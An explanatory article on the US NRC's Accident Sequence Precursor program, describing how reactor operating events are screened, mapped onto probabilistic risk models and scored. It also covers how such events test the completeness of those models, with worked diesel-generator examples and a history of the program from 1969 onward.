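# Accident sequence precursor programs as tests of what risk models leave out

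## Why operating events can test a risk model

An accident sequence precursor program examines things that have gone wrong at working plants and estimates how close each one came to a severe accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, has run such a program since 1979. Its staff read the reports that plant operators must file after specified kinds of event, pick out the serious ones, and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that severe damage to the reactor would have followed. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page states that the program's purpose is to identify, document and rank these events. An event counts as a precursor if the calculated probability of severe damage reaches a set threshold.

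Analyzing operating events also tests a plant's risk model. The model lists the ways the plant could reach a severe accident, so a real event that isn't on the list points to something the model leaves out.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

The severe accident here is core damage. A reactor's core holds its fuel, which keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails, the fuel overheats and can melt. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists the ways a plant can reach core damage and estimates how often each would occur.

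An accident sequence is an initiating event followed by the particular failures that lead to a bad outcome. For example, a nuclear plant might draw power for its pumps from the public grid and keep two diesel generators in reserve. If a storm cuts the grid connection, that is the initiating event, and one of the diesels must start. If neither does, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can keep water moving for some hours, which gives the staff that long to restore power. Core damage follows only if that pump also fails before power returns.

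Analysts find such chains with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts at the initiating event and runs forward in time, branching wherever a system can work or fail. A fault tree starts at a failure, such as "no power from the diesels", and works backward through its possible causes. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describe both as ways of taking a manageable piece from one enormous diagram, in which "and" and "or" connect causes to effects. An "and" joins the two diesels because both must fail before diesel power is lost. Either a flat battery or a blocked fuel line can stop a single diesel, so those causes are joined by an "or". The scheme is crude in places. A valve can leak as well as open or close, and a branch marked "fire" or "no fire" cannot show the size of a fire.

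Numbers then go on the branches. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that the plant loses the grid once in 20 years, that each diesel fails to start one time in 50, and that the steam-driven pump gives out too early one time in 10. If the diesels fail independently of each other, both fail one time in 2,500. Multiplying along the chain gives

1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10 = 1/500,000 per year.

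The model repeats this for every sequence on its list and adds up the results. The sum is the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year.

The one-in-2,500 chance that both diesels fail assumes that they fail independently. Suppose instead that one diesel failure in ten is a common-cause failure, meaning that its cause disables both machines, as a bad delivery of fuel to a shared tank could. The chance that both fail then rises to about one in 430, and the frequency of the whole sequence rises nearly sixfold. The diagram looks the same whether or not the calculation includes common-cause failures.

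### Completeness

Completeness is the degree to which a risk model contains all the sequences that matter to the total risk. No model contains every sequence. Lewis and colleagues point out that a real plant has perhaps billions of possible sequences, and they call completeness in the mathematical sense "conceptually impossible". They ask instead for reasonable assurance that the omitted sequences add little, and they count an omission as significant if it changes the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

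A risk model can omit an accident sequence for two reasons. Analysts may have dropped known sequences that looked improbable, which they can check by making rough estimates for the discarded sequences and adding them up. They may also have lacked the engineering insight to identify a sequence in the first place, and no amount of work inside the model can settle whether that happened. The core damage frequency (CDF) is a sum over the listed sequences, so a missing sequence contributes zero to it. The omission doesn't widen the error band either, because analysts compute the band from the same list.

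The regulator's later guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), keeps this distinction. It separates completeness uncertainty from parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers fed into a model, and model uncertainty, which concerns how to represent something in it. Some gaps are known. For example, a plant may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may have left out fires that an earthquake starts. An analyst can calculate a pessimistic bound for these gaps and show that the missing piece is small. That method works only for gaps someone has noticed. For the rest, the guidance relies on safety margins and on monitoring what happens.

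Testing a risk model by counting accidents would take far too long. In 1978 the largest commercial reactors had accumulated some 300 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year), and no commercial reactor had melted its core. With 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only core-melt frequencies above about one in 100 per reactor-year. Estimates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 would both have been consistent with it.

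The individual failures that make up an accident happen much more often than the accident itself. If 100 plants like the invented one ran for ten years, the chance that the full sequence would damage any core is one in 500. The plants would lose the grid about 50 times, and in about two of those cases one diesel would fail to start. Monthly tests of the diesels would add 24,000 starts and about 480 failures. Operators would see nearly every part of the sequence except the core damage at its end. They would also see whatever else went wrong in those 1,000 reactor-years, including events missing from the model.

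### How the program began

In 1957 a government study, WASH-740, put an upper bound on the consequences of a large reactor accident, but experts then did not think anyone could estimate its probability. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, set out to calculate both. It added up the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures, and was the first PRA of a nuclear plant. Officials had misgivings from the start. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* records that one of them, Hanauer, asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the published study for incomplete data, flawed calculations and its comparisons with other risks.

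In July 1977 the NRC chartered a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group thought the method of event trees and fault trees was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, but it had a much lower opinion of the study's numbers. The study had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. The group could not tell whether the study's core melt probability was too high or too low, but it concluded that the stated error bands were too narrow.

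The members disagreed about whether the study had missed important accident sequences. Some were reassured that nobody since 1975 had shown a new sequence to be important enough to double or triple the estimated risk. They reasoned that after several hundred reactor-years, precursors of any major accident the study had overlooked should have begun to appear, and none had, with the possible exception of the March 1975 fire that burned through cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. They concluded that missing sequences might add anything from a small increment to a small multiple of the calculated risk, but not a factor of ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence about the total probability of so many known and unknown sequences.

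The lack of known forerunners is weak reassurance, because nobody had been looking for them with a method that would recognise one. The group partly acknowledged this when it said that if any had occurred, they had "so far escaped recognition". It therefore recommended that potentially significant sequences and precursors get, "as they appear", the same kind of analysis the study had used, with peer review of the results.

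The NRC (1979) replied on 18 January with a policy statement in which it withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. Ten weeks later, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and part of the core melted. The precursor program started that summer in response to the Lewis report, but according to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, the accident made the program more urgent and narrowed its scope. People wanted to know how likely another Three Mile Island was, whether the existing PRAs could have predicted the first one, and how close other plants had already come. Sattison, who worked on the program's models, regretted the timing because these questions shifted the program toward scoring individual events after the fact and away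 from broader work such as classifying precursors by how often they occur.

### What the program set out to do

At first the program's sponsors kept its objective vague on purpose, to leave room for experiment. They had settled on three objectives by October 1983, when Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, a memorandum from the NRC's head of research to its head of reactor regulation, listed them in order of priority:

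1. to identify, from operating events, the sequences most likely to have led to severe core damage;
2. to search operating events for elements or precursors of sequences that current PRAs predicted poorly or not at all;
3. to estimate the frequencies and trends of system failures, and of severe core damage overall, for comparison with the PRAs' own figures.

The second objective is to test the models' completeness. An attachment to the memorandum identifies two expected areas of omission, common-cause failures and human "errors of commission", in which an operator does something harmful rather than failing to do something needed. The attachment also quotes the Lewis report as saying that unidentified sequences might contribute "a small increment", but its cuts make the passage more favorable to the models. The full passage also allowed for a small multiple and attributed this view to only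 some of the group.

By 2004 the wording had changed. In *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, Reyes (2004) told the NRC's commissioners that the program had four objectives: to track trends in core damage risk, to provide "a partial check on dominant core damage scenarios" that PRAs predict, to give feedback to regulators, and to evaluate NRC programs as needed. Under the 1983 instruction, analysts start from the events and ask what the models lack, whereas under the 2004 wording they start from the scenarios that the models already rank highest and ask whether experience supports them. Analysts could still find a missing sequence this way, but they are no longer told to look for one. Practitioners still held the older idea. Sattison argued the same year that if analysts meet noteworthy events that they cannot map onto the risk models, the models may be inadequate.

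### Three tests of a model

Precursors can test a PRA's list of sequences, the failure probabilities on its branches, and its total frequency. These tests need very different amounts of evidence, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A single event can show that a risk model's list of accident sequences is incomplete. If a plant suffers a disturbance or failure for which the model has no branch, the list omitted at least one item. Determining whether the omission matters to the total risk takes a calculation. Whether an event counts as missing also depends on how detailed the list is meant to be. Minogue separates the accident sequence, which a good PRA should contain, from the specific way in which a component fails, which he did not think any PRA could reliably foresee. For example, a list may include the loss of the grid followed by the failure of both diesels, but omit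 the wrongly set relay that stopped them. An event that does fit the model confirms only the branches it passed through.

Testing a risk model's failure probabilities requires counts of failures and of demands. The Lewis report gives an early example of a probability estimated with almost no such data. It concerns the scram system, which shuts a reactor down quickly by inserting its control rods. The Reactor Safety Study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would fail together, but had almost no data on joint failures. It used the geometric mean of the answers from two models, one in which rods fail independently and another in which one rod failure in a hundred makes all the rods fail. The result was one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in a million, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

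Operating experience also provided a way to estimate the reliability of the scram system as a whole. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had found that the scram system did not work. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of operation, or 0.0015 failures per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would not work when needed is about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. The study had considered scram failure, so the event did not reveal a missing sequence. It suggested that the study's estimate was too low, though one event is weak evidence even for that.

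The total frequency of core damage is the hardest to test. The program's early analysts estimated it by adding up the calculated probabilities of core damage for all the precursors in a period and dividing by the reactor-years. Minogue warned that this was the program's least reliable frequency, although it was also the best known and most disputed. People have observed and counted initiating events, but each further step along the event tree relies more on extrapolation, and core damage is the last step.

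The comparison with the PRAs is also not fully independent. When the event reports contained too few failures to estimate a probability, the analysts used PRA results, so part of the check compares a PRA with figures from other PRAs. The program also used its own event trees. If a sequence is missing from both the program's trees and the PRA's, and its early stages have not yet occurred at any plant, neither total includes it. The two totals can then agree even though both are too low.

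## How a plant event is selected, placed in the model and scored

Events usually enter the precursor program through mandatory reports from plant operators, called licensee event reports (LERs). Of the 165 LERs issued in 2024, 141 were set aside after a first reading and 24 went to analysts, who ruled out another 16. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the remaining eight yielded nine precursors, because the program counts by reactor and one faulty diesel generator affected both reactors at the Susquehanna plant. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding on an event for which the operator had issued no LER. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the counts for the following year.

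An event can expose a gap in a risk model only if it passes every screening stage, so the rules at each stage matter as much as the final calculation.

### Screening the reports

The Idaho National Laboratory, which works for the NRC as a contractor, does the first reading. Its reviewers compare each LER with a list of criteria that the NRC first developed in 1988 and has changed several times since. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the current list. A report goes forward if it describes any of the following:

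- a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) with complications, such as two or more control rods that fail to insert;
- a trip that involves a recognised initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, a ruptured steam generator tube or a leak of reactor coolant;
- the loss of one or more trains of an important safety system, a train being one of several parallel sets of equipment that can do the same job;
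- an event that the operator's own PRA puts at a core damage probability of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) or more;
- any other event that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage.

Only the criterion based on the reviewers' experience can select an event that nobody anticipated, because every other criterion refers to a list or calculation prepared beforehand.

Some failures never reach the reviewers. Operators do not typically issue an LER when a single train fails in a system that has several, and the program does not evaluate security-related reports. The program learned of the tenth precursor of 2024 from the NRC's inspectors rather than from an LER. A diesel generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed during a 24-hour test in October, and the annual report lists it as out of action for 94 days.

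There are also fewer reports to review. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) put the number that got a complete review at 300 to 400 a year, and the 2024 edition puts it at 100 to 200. Analysts now have about half as many reported events in which they might notice something unexpected.

### Ruling out a candidate early

A pessimistic calculation is often enough to rule out one of the remaining reports without a full analysis. The analyst assumes that the equipment did not work at all for the longest plausible time, runs the plant's model, and stops if the result is below the program's threshold.

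Other grounds for dismissing an event need no calculation. The equipment may have been impaired but still able to do its job, or it may have been out of service for less time than the plant's operating rules allow. The NRC also lets analysts dismiss an event when a calculation isn't readily feasible and other considerations suggest minimal risk. An event that fits the model badly could therefore be dismissed without anyone calculating its risk.

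The annual report shows how these rules worked in 2024. At Dresden 2, staff found air in the pipework of an emergency injection system. A later engineering evaluation concluded that the system would have worked anyway, so the analyst dropped the case. At Hatch 2, electronic noise from a failed circuit card closed a steam valve and disabled the same kind of system for about four hours. The plant's rules allowed the system to be out of service for 14 days, and the analyst dropped that case too.

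The Watts Bar 2 case is more relevant to completeness. One train of the system that removes leftover heat from the reactor was out for planned maintenance when an operator mistakenly closed a valve on the other train, leaving the plant with neither for four minutes. NRC inspectors used screening questions to rate the mistake as having very low safety significance, and the precursor program accepted their rating. That is reasonable for ranking events by risk, but the operator had made an error of commission, which the program's founders expected PRAs to represent poorly. Although the four-minute duration determines how much risk the mistake added that day, it has no bearing on whether the plant's model accounts for an operator disabling the last working train.

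### Overlapping outages

Two faults that matter little separately can matter a great deal if they overlap. The program calls such overlaps windowed events. Suppose a diesel fails its monthly test and the investigation shows that it could not have run since the previous test. If the other diesel spent five days of that month in maintenance, the plant had no working diesel for those five days and nobody knew. A fault can also overlap with a trip. If a backup pump fails a test 20 days after a trip in which it wasn't needed, and the fault already existed during the trip, the plant had one fewer backup that day than its staff believed.

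Analysts look for overlaps by reading the plant's other LERs, going back at most a year. The NRC acknowledges that this search has gaps. Analysts now finish some cases before the operator issues a later LER that would have revealed an overlap, and they do not redo a finished analysis. They consider the overlap when they evaluate the later report, if that report passes the initial screening. Because single-train failures seldom produce an LER, analysts also consult inspection reports and the NRC's regional risk specialists.

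Planned maintenance poses a different problem because the model already includes some of it. The NRC's models assume that a diesel is out for testing or maintenance 1.48 per cent of the time, or about 32 hours in three months. If one diesel was unable to run for three months and the other spent 15 hours of that time in maintenance, the maintenance time assumed in the model already covers the overlap.

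The allowance would not cover a case in which one diesel could not have run at any time in a 15-day period and the other was in maintenance for seven of those days, because the allowance for 15 days is only about five hours. (The NRC's published example multiplies by seven days instead of 15 and gets 2.5 hours, which leads to the same decision.) The analyst then splits the period into eight days with one diesel unavailable and seven with both unavailable, calculates the added risk of each part, and adds the results.

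### When an inspection result stands in for an analysis

NRC inspectors use a separate risk evaluation, the Significance Determination Process, to measure how serious an operator's failing was. The result is a color based on the added core damage probability. Green means below 10⁻⁶, white means 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, yellow means 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and red means above 10⁻⁴. Since 2006 the precursor program has used the inspectors' color as its own result where it can, to avoid duplicate work.

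This substitution has limits because the two programs measure different things. Inspectors evaluate a performance deficiency, something the operator did wrong, and consider only the equipment it affected. Precursor analysts consider everything that was out of order at the time, whether or not anyone was at fault. They must therefore do an independent analysis if the reactor tripped, if the inspectors found no deficiency, or if problems overlapped in a way the inspectors did not consider.

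A diesel failure at the Sequoyah plant in 2023 shows why the program needs its own analysis when there is no performance deficiency. Inspectors at first treated the failure as a deficiency above the green level. On review the NRC concluded that there was no performance deficiency, so the inspection process produced no final risk figure. The precursor analysts then did their own calculation and got 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, which made the failure a precursor at both.

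Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 nevertheless came from inspection findings, and two from independent analyses. The ten-year share from inspection findings has fallen, though, from 69 per cent in 2016 to 51 per cent in 2024, according to the NRC. The staff do not always apply the rule about trips, since the 2024 list gives a white finding as the result for an automatic trip at South Texas 2.

Adopting a color as the score loses information. A white finding could stand for 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ or 9 × 10⁻⁶, and seven of the ten precursors in 2024 have no more exact score. It also makes the precursor count depend on inspection policy. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) asked the NRC's commissioners to approve changes to the inspection program and to how inspectors screen findings. If those changes lead to fewer findings, the precursor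 count could fall even if the plants run exactly as before.

### Running the model

For an independent analysis, the analyst uses the plant's SPAR model, the NRC's standardized risk model of that plant. The model runs in SAPHIRE (Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations), a program that reduces the model's event trees and fault trees to cut sets. A cut set is a minimal combination of failures that causes core damage after a given initiating event. For a plant with two diesels and a steam-driven pump, one cut set is a loss of grid power, independent failures of both diesels, and a failure of the pump. Another replaces the two independent diesel failures with a single common-cause failure of both.

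The analyst changes the entries in the model to match what happened, then reruns the model. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) describes this as mapping observed failures, degradations and outages into a risk model. What the analyst calculates depends on whether the reactor tripped.

If it did, the result is a conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

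CCDP = P(core damage, given the observed initiating event and the observed failures)

The analyst gives the initiating event that occurred a probability of 1 and removes the other initiating events from the calculation. The result is a probability rather than a rate per year.

If the reactor did not trip, the event is a degraded condition, and the result is an increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the exposure time T, the period for which the equipment could not do its job:

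ΔCDP = CCDP over T, given the failed equipment − baseline core damage probability over T

No initiating event has occurred in this case, so each term covers all the initiating events that might have occurred during T. For the small probabilities involved, this comes to

ΔCDP ≈ (CDF with the equipment failed − baseline CDF) × T.

Subtracting the baseline leaves only the risk that the fault added. When a reactor trips while equipment is already degraded, the analyst calculates both measures and the program records the higher one.

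The calculation treats failures and successes differently. If one diesel failed to start but the other started and ran, the analyst sets the first diesel's failure to "true", meaning certain, and leaves the second diesel's ordinary chance of failure in place. If the analyst treated every success as certain too, every score would be zero, because in each of these events some equipment or person succeeded in preventing core melt. The score measures how much protection remained after the observed failures, and how reliable that protection generally is.

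An observed failure also changes the estimate for equipment that did not fail. The failure of one diesel may have a common cause that also affects the other, so the analyst raises the probability that the second diesel fails too. The conference paper *Research Activities Associated with the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failures* records discussion between the NRC and the nuclear industry about how far to raise that probability.

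### A worked example

The following figures are for a hypothetical plant. Each of its two diesel generators has a 0.02 probability of failing when the grid is lost, which includes a 0.0002 probability that both fail from a common cause. If both fail, the probability of core damage is 0.0785. This accounts for everything else that would still have to go wrong, such as the steam-driven pump failing and power not being restored in time.

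Take first a loss of grid power in which both diesels start. The chance that both would have failed is

0.02 × 0.02 + 0.0002 = 0.0006,

and multiplying by 0.0785 gives a CCDP of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

Now suppose that one diesel fails to start. Its failure becomes certain, and what counts is the chance that the other fails as well. Of every hundred failures of a given diesel, one is a common-cause failure that takes the other diesel with it. The second diesel's chance of failure is therefore no longer 0.02 but

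0.0006 / 0.02 = 0.03.

The CCDP is 0.03 × 0.0785 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻³, about 50 times higher than when both diesels start. If the first diesel had instead been out for planned maintenance, its absence would not be evidence of a shared fault, so the second diesel would keep its probability of 0.02 and the CCDP would be about 1.6 × 10⁻³.

For a degraded condition, suppose that the plant loses the grid 0.03 times a year and that a diesel turns out to have been unable to start for 30 days, during which the grid stayed up. The added risk is

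0.03 × 30/365 × (0.002355 − 0.000047) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁶.

The failed diesel is the same in both cases. The score is about 400 times lower here because the plant had only a small chance of losing grid power in those 30 days.

| What happened | Chance that neither diesel would run after a grid loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grid lost, both diesels start | 0.0006 | CCDP 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Grid lost, one diesel out for maintenance | 0.02 | CCDP 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
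| Grid lost, one diesel fails to start | 0.03 | CCDP 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Grid not lost, one diesel failed for 30 days | 0.03 | ΔCDP 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Grid not lost, one diesel failed for 15 days, the other in maintenance for 7 of them | 0.03 for 8 days, then 1 for 7 days | ΔCDP 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last row shows why analysts search for overlaps. Without the maintenance, 15 days with one failed diesel would score about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The seven days with no diesel raise the score more than sixteenfold.

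A real event resembles the third row. In February 1996, transformer faults during a storm cut the grid supply to the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina while one of its emergency diesels could not supply its part of the plant. Operators restored that supply after 2 hours and 25 minutes. The NRC lists the event at 2 × 10⁻³.

If one in ten diesel failures at the illustrative plant were common-cause failures, instead of one in a hundred, the second diesel's chance of failure would rise to about 0.12 and the CCDP to about 9 × 10⁻³. Common-cause failures are rare, so there is little data for estimating that fraction.

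### The thresholds

A degraded condition counts as a precursor if its ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶. In the illustrative plant, a single failed diesel would reach that level in a little over five days.

The threshold for initiating events differs from plant to plant. The analyst takes the plant's CCDP for two kinds of trip: one with a permanent loss of main feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor in normal operation, and one with a permanent loss of the condenser, which gets rid of that heat. If the larger CCDP is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes that plant's threshold. The NRC introduced this rule in 1988 to keep uncomplicated trips off the list.

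As a result, an event can be left off the list while one with a lower score is counted. In March 2024 a transformer at Waterford failed and caught fire. The reactor tripped, half of the plant's safety equipment lost its outside supply and had to run on a diesel generator, and operators had to correct the flow of feedwater by hand. The NRC calculated a CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for an initiating event, so the event was not counted as a precursor. Four months later South Texas 1 lost its grid supply and tripped, and that event was counted with a score of 4 × 10⁻⁶. A count of precursors therefore mixes events that had to meet different thresholds. Even within Waterford, the threshold for an initiating event is 18 times the threshold for a degraded condition.

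Above the basic threshold, the program calls a precursor "important" at 10⁻⁴ and "significant" at 10⁻³. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. The latest on its list dates from February 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found serious damage to the head of the reactor vessel. The analysts assessed this damage together with problems in the emergency cooling equipment and calculated 6 × 10⁻³.

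From 2015 to 2024 the program identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Only two were important, both losses of grid power, and together they account for about 65 per cent of the risk the program calculated for all 74. The typical precursor is much less serious. In 2024, six of the ten precursors involved emergency diesels or their supporting equipment, and none of the ten had a final score above the white band.

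### Where the analyst has to judge

The arithmetic is simple once the analyst has decided what to put into it. Much of the NRC's handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), covers those decisions.

The analyst must decide whether the equipment had failed at all. If a pump delivers only 500 gallons a minute when the plant's operating rules require 600, the analyst does not count it as failed if 500 would have kept the core cool. Likewise, a diesel generator that takes 20 seconds to pick up its load instead of the required ten may still be fast enough for every accident in the model. For cases between full failure and a harmless defect, the analyst raises the probability of failure based on an engineering estimate. When nobody can tell how bad the damage was, analysts tend to assume complete failure. The NRC considers that reasonable if it makes little difference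 to the result, and otherwise wants the assumption stated.

The analyst also has to set the exposure time. If a diesel failed because of something that happened when workers last shut it down, the analyst counts the whole interval since then. If corrosion or wear could have disabled it at any moment in between, the analyst counts half the interval. In either case the analyst adds the repair time. In the 30-day example, counting the full interval gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, and counting half gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁶.

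Equipment that wears out while running needs a different rule, because it must run for 24 hours in a modeled accident. Suppose a machine runs for four hours in each monthly test and breaks down in September, after running for a total of 36 hours. It passed every earlier test, but for the last six months it had less than 24 hours of running time left and would have failed partway through a real emergency. The exposure time is therefore six months.

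The handbook usually limits the exposure time to one year, even for a design error present since construction. Analysts mention the longer duration in words. The limit suits a program that compares one year's events with another's, but the score for a fault that went unnoticed for 20 years is about a twentieth of the risk the plant ran.

Recovery can change a score just as much. Analysts first calculate the score assuming that the staff repair nothing, then consider what the staff could have done in the time available. Suppose that, in the illustrative grid loss with one failed diesel, the analyst gives the staff a 60 per cent chance of getting that diesel running before the core is damaged. The CCDP falls from 2.4 × 10⁻³ to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, and the event is no longer a significant precursor. The 60 per cent comes from records of past repairs or an analysis of how people perform under pressure,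 not from a test.

Standard methods for analysing human performance also rest on judgment. In one method in the handbook, the analyst decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action, or both, and then adjusts a standard error probability for circumstances such as lack of time or stress. The analyst must also decide whether one error makes the next more likely. A crew that has misread the state of the plant will probably misread it again at the next step, so treating the two errors as independent would understate the risk.

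Most SPAR models do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, so the ΔCDP calculated for a failed pump leaves out the chance that a fire would have made the pump necessary. The analyst makes a rough estimate of the missing risk from other sources, which may include the operator's own fire PRA or a study from the mid-1990s. Only fires that would have disabled the other pumps able to do the same job matter, because the failed pump was already unavailable. The result is often only a judgment about whether the omitted hazard would raise the event above the threshold.

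This procedure is hardest to apply when the model has no element for the failure. When a component fails in a test in a way that its fault tree does not include, the NRC instructs analysts to add that failure mode and set it to "true". In every detailed analysis, analysts compare the event with the existing model, change the model where necessary, and check the results for errors and incompleteness. For unusual events, they may also depart from the standard methods if they explain the departure.

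Adding a failure mode to a fault tree is easy if the consequence is familiar, because the rest of the model still applies. It is much harder if the event started a chain that has no event tree, because the analyst must then work out what would have come next and how likely each step was, perhaps without data. The score looks the same in either case, and the annual report lists each precursor's plant, date, exposure time and result but doesn't record whether the analyst had to change the model. In the 2024 report's closing observations, the NRC states that it had identified no new component failure modes or mechanisms, but it doesn't explain there how its staff had looked for them.

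### Review

A second analyst and the branch head check every evaluation of a report that passed the initial screening, including those that score below the threshold. Division management also reviews every analysis that exceeds the threshold. The NRC then sends the preliminary analysis to the plant's operator, who has 30 days to comment. Until 2024, the NRC sent operators only analyses with scores of 10⁻⁴ or more.

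The company that operates a plant knows it better than the NRC's analysts do, and can correct their account of what happened or point to equipment they overlooked. Suppose the analysts have scored a trip in which one train of backup feedwater was unavailable, and the company replies that the plant has another standby pump. The NRC will credit the pump if the plant's documents describe it, procedures for its use existed at the time, the plant's operators had trained on it, and they would have had enough time to use it without making other repairs less likely. The NRC gives no credit for anything installed or written after the event.

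Operators have more reason to point out a means of recovery missing from the model, which would lower the score, than a missing way for the plant to fail, which would raise it. The NRC's guidance to operators has a section on claiming additional recovery measures but no corresponding section on additional failures.

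## The first test, 1969 to 1981: missing sequences and a disputed total

The first precursor analysts had no SPAR models and little contact with the plants they scored. They worked mostly from short abstracts of event reports and from safety documents that operators had filed with the NRC. The NRC had assigned the work to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a contractor, Science Applications, Inc. (SAI), did much of it. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) reported the results for 1969 to 1979. American commercial reactors ran for 432 reactor-years in that period, and part of the core melted in one reactor, at Three Mile Island.

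Reviewers spent much of 1982 and 1983 arguing about the core damage frequency the analysts had calculated, although the events were better evidence of which accident sequences the PRAs had missed.

### From 19,400 reports to 169 precursors

Analysts read the abstracts of about 19,400 LERs and selected 529 for closer review. Four of their six criteria covered failed systems, multiple failures, real demands on safety equipment, and losses of grid power or rarer initiating events. Under the other two, which were more open, an analyst could select an event because the plant's behavior had differed from the design assumptions, or because experience suggested that the event could have led toward core damage. The NRC's current screening list keeps the criterion based on experience but not the one about design assumptions.

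The analysts then looked up each plant's design and kept 169 events as precursors. An event qualified if it disabled a function that the plant would need after an initiating event, degraded two or more such functions, or was itself an unusual initiating event. Unlike today, there was no numerical threshold. The analysts calculated probabilities afterwards to rank the 169 events, and treated the 52 that scored about 10⁻³ or more as significant.

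This screening missed some events. When the analysts reread a tenth of the abstracts, they found four more that they should have selected, and estimated that the first reading had caught 83 per cent of the relevant ones. The minutes of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, record another event that was found late, in which the core of the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin was partly uncovered (ACRS, 1983).

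To score an event, the analysts placed it in a standard event tree, using one set of trees for pressurized-water reactors and another for boiling-water reactors, the two main American designs. Each tree started from an initiating event: a loss of main feedwater, a loss of grid power, a leak of reactor coolant or a break in a steam line. The branches were broad functions such as "high-pressure injection" and did not show the pumps and valves that performed them at a particular plant. If no initiating event had occurred, the analysts assumed one that would have made the failed equipment necessary. At Maine Yankee in February 1973, for example, ice from a storm kept one emergency injection valve shut and stopped a second from opening fully. The analysts scored the fault as if a small coolant leak had happened while the valves were frozen.

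Each system failure also got a weight for how easily the staff could have reversed it. The weight was 0.1 if they could have corrected the failure quickly from the control room, 0.5 if someone could have fixed it at the equipment, and 1.0 if no quick repair was possible. The analysts used these weights to estimate failure probabilities as well. They found eight failures of backup feedwater at pressurized-water reactors, and the weights added up to 6.1. They estimated that plants had called on the system 5,624 times, so the probability of failure was

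6.1 / 5,624 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³ per demand.

The Reactor Safety Study had put it at 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, about 30 times lower. Most of the other probabilities agreed with that study's to within a factor of ten. SAI later set up a separate team to review the work. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (the NRC's number for the 1982 report), Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) noted that more than half of the feedwater failures had occurred at plants whose backup feedwater systems an NRC reliability study had rated as fairly dependable. Eight events are a small sample, but they suggest that the rating had missed something about how these systems fail.

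The follow-up covered 1980 and 1981. From about 8,200 abstracts the analysts drew 56 precursors of comparable significance, though only eight scored above 10⁻³.

### The three largest events

Three events scored far higher than the rest in the 1982 ranking. Three Mile Island scored 1.0 because core damage had occurred. The Browns Ferry fire scored 0.39, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco, in California, scored 0.25. The next events on the list scored about 0.025.

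The Browns Ferry fire started among electrical cables on 22 March 1975. About 20 minutes later the operators noticed instruments behaving strangely, and half an hour after the fire began they shut the reactor down. They soon lost the electrical boards that fed several cooling systems. Valves in the main steam lines then closed, cutting off the steam that drove the main feedwater pumps. The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure so that ordinary low-pressure pumps could push water in. In the evening they lost control of the relief valves for nearly four hours. The water stayed at least 1.2 meters above the fuel throughout, and normal shutdown cooling resumed early the next morning.

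No PRA of a nuclear plant had been completed when the Browns Ferry fire broke out. The final Reactor Safety Study came out seven months later and included a fault tree for the fire. The functions failed in an unremarkable order, which the precursor analysts fitted into their standard tree for a loss of feedwater. A model built from independent failures would have gotten the probability wrong, because the fire disabled several cooling systems at once. The fire therefore exposed a missing common cause more than a missing sequence.

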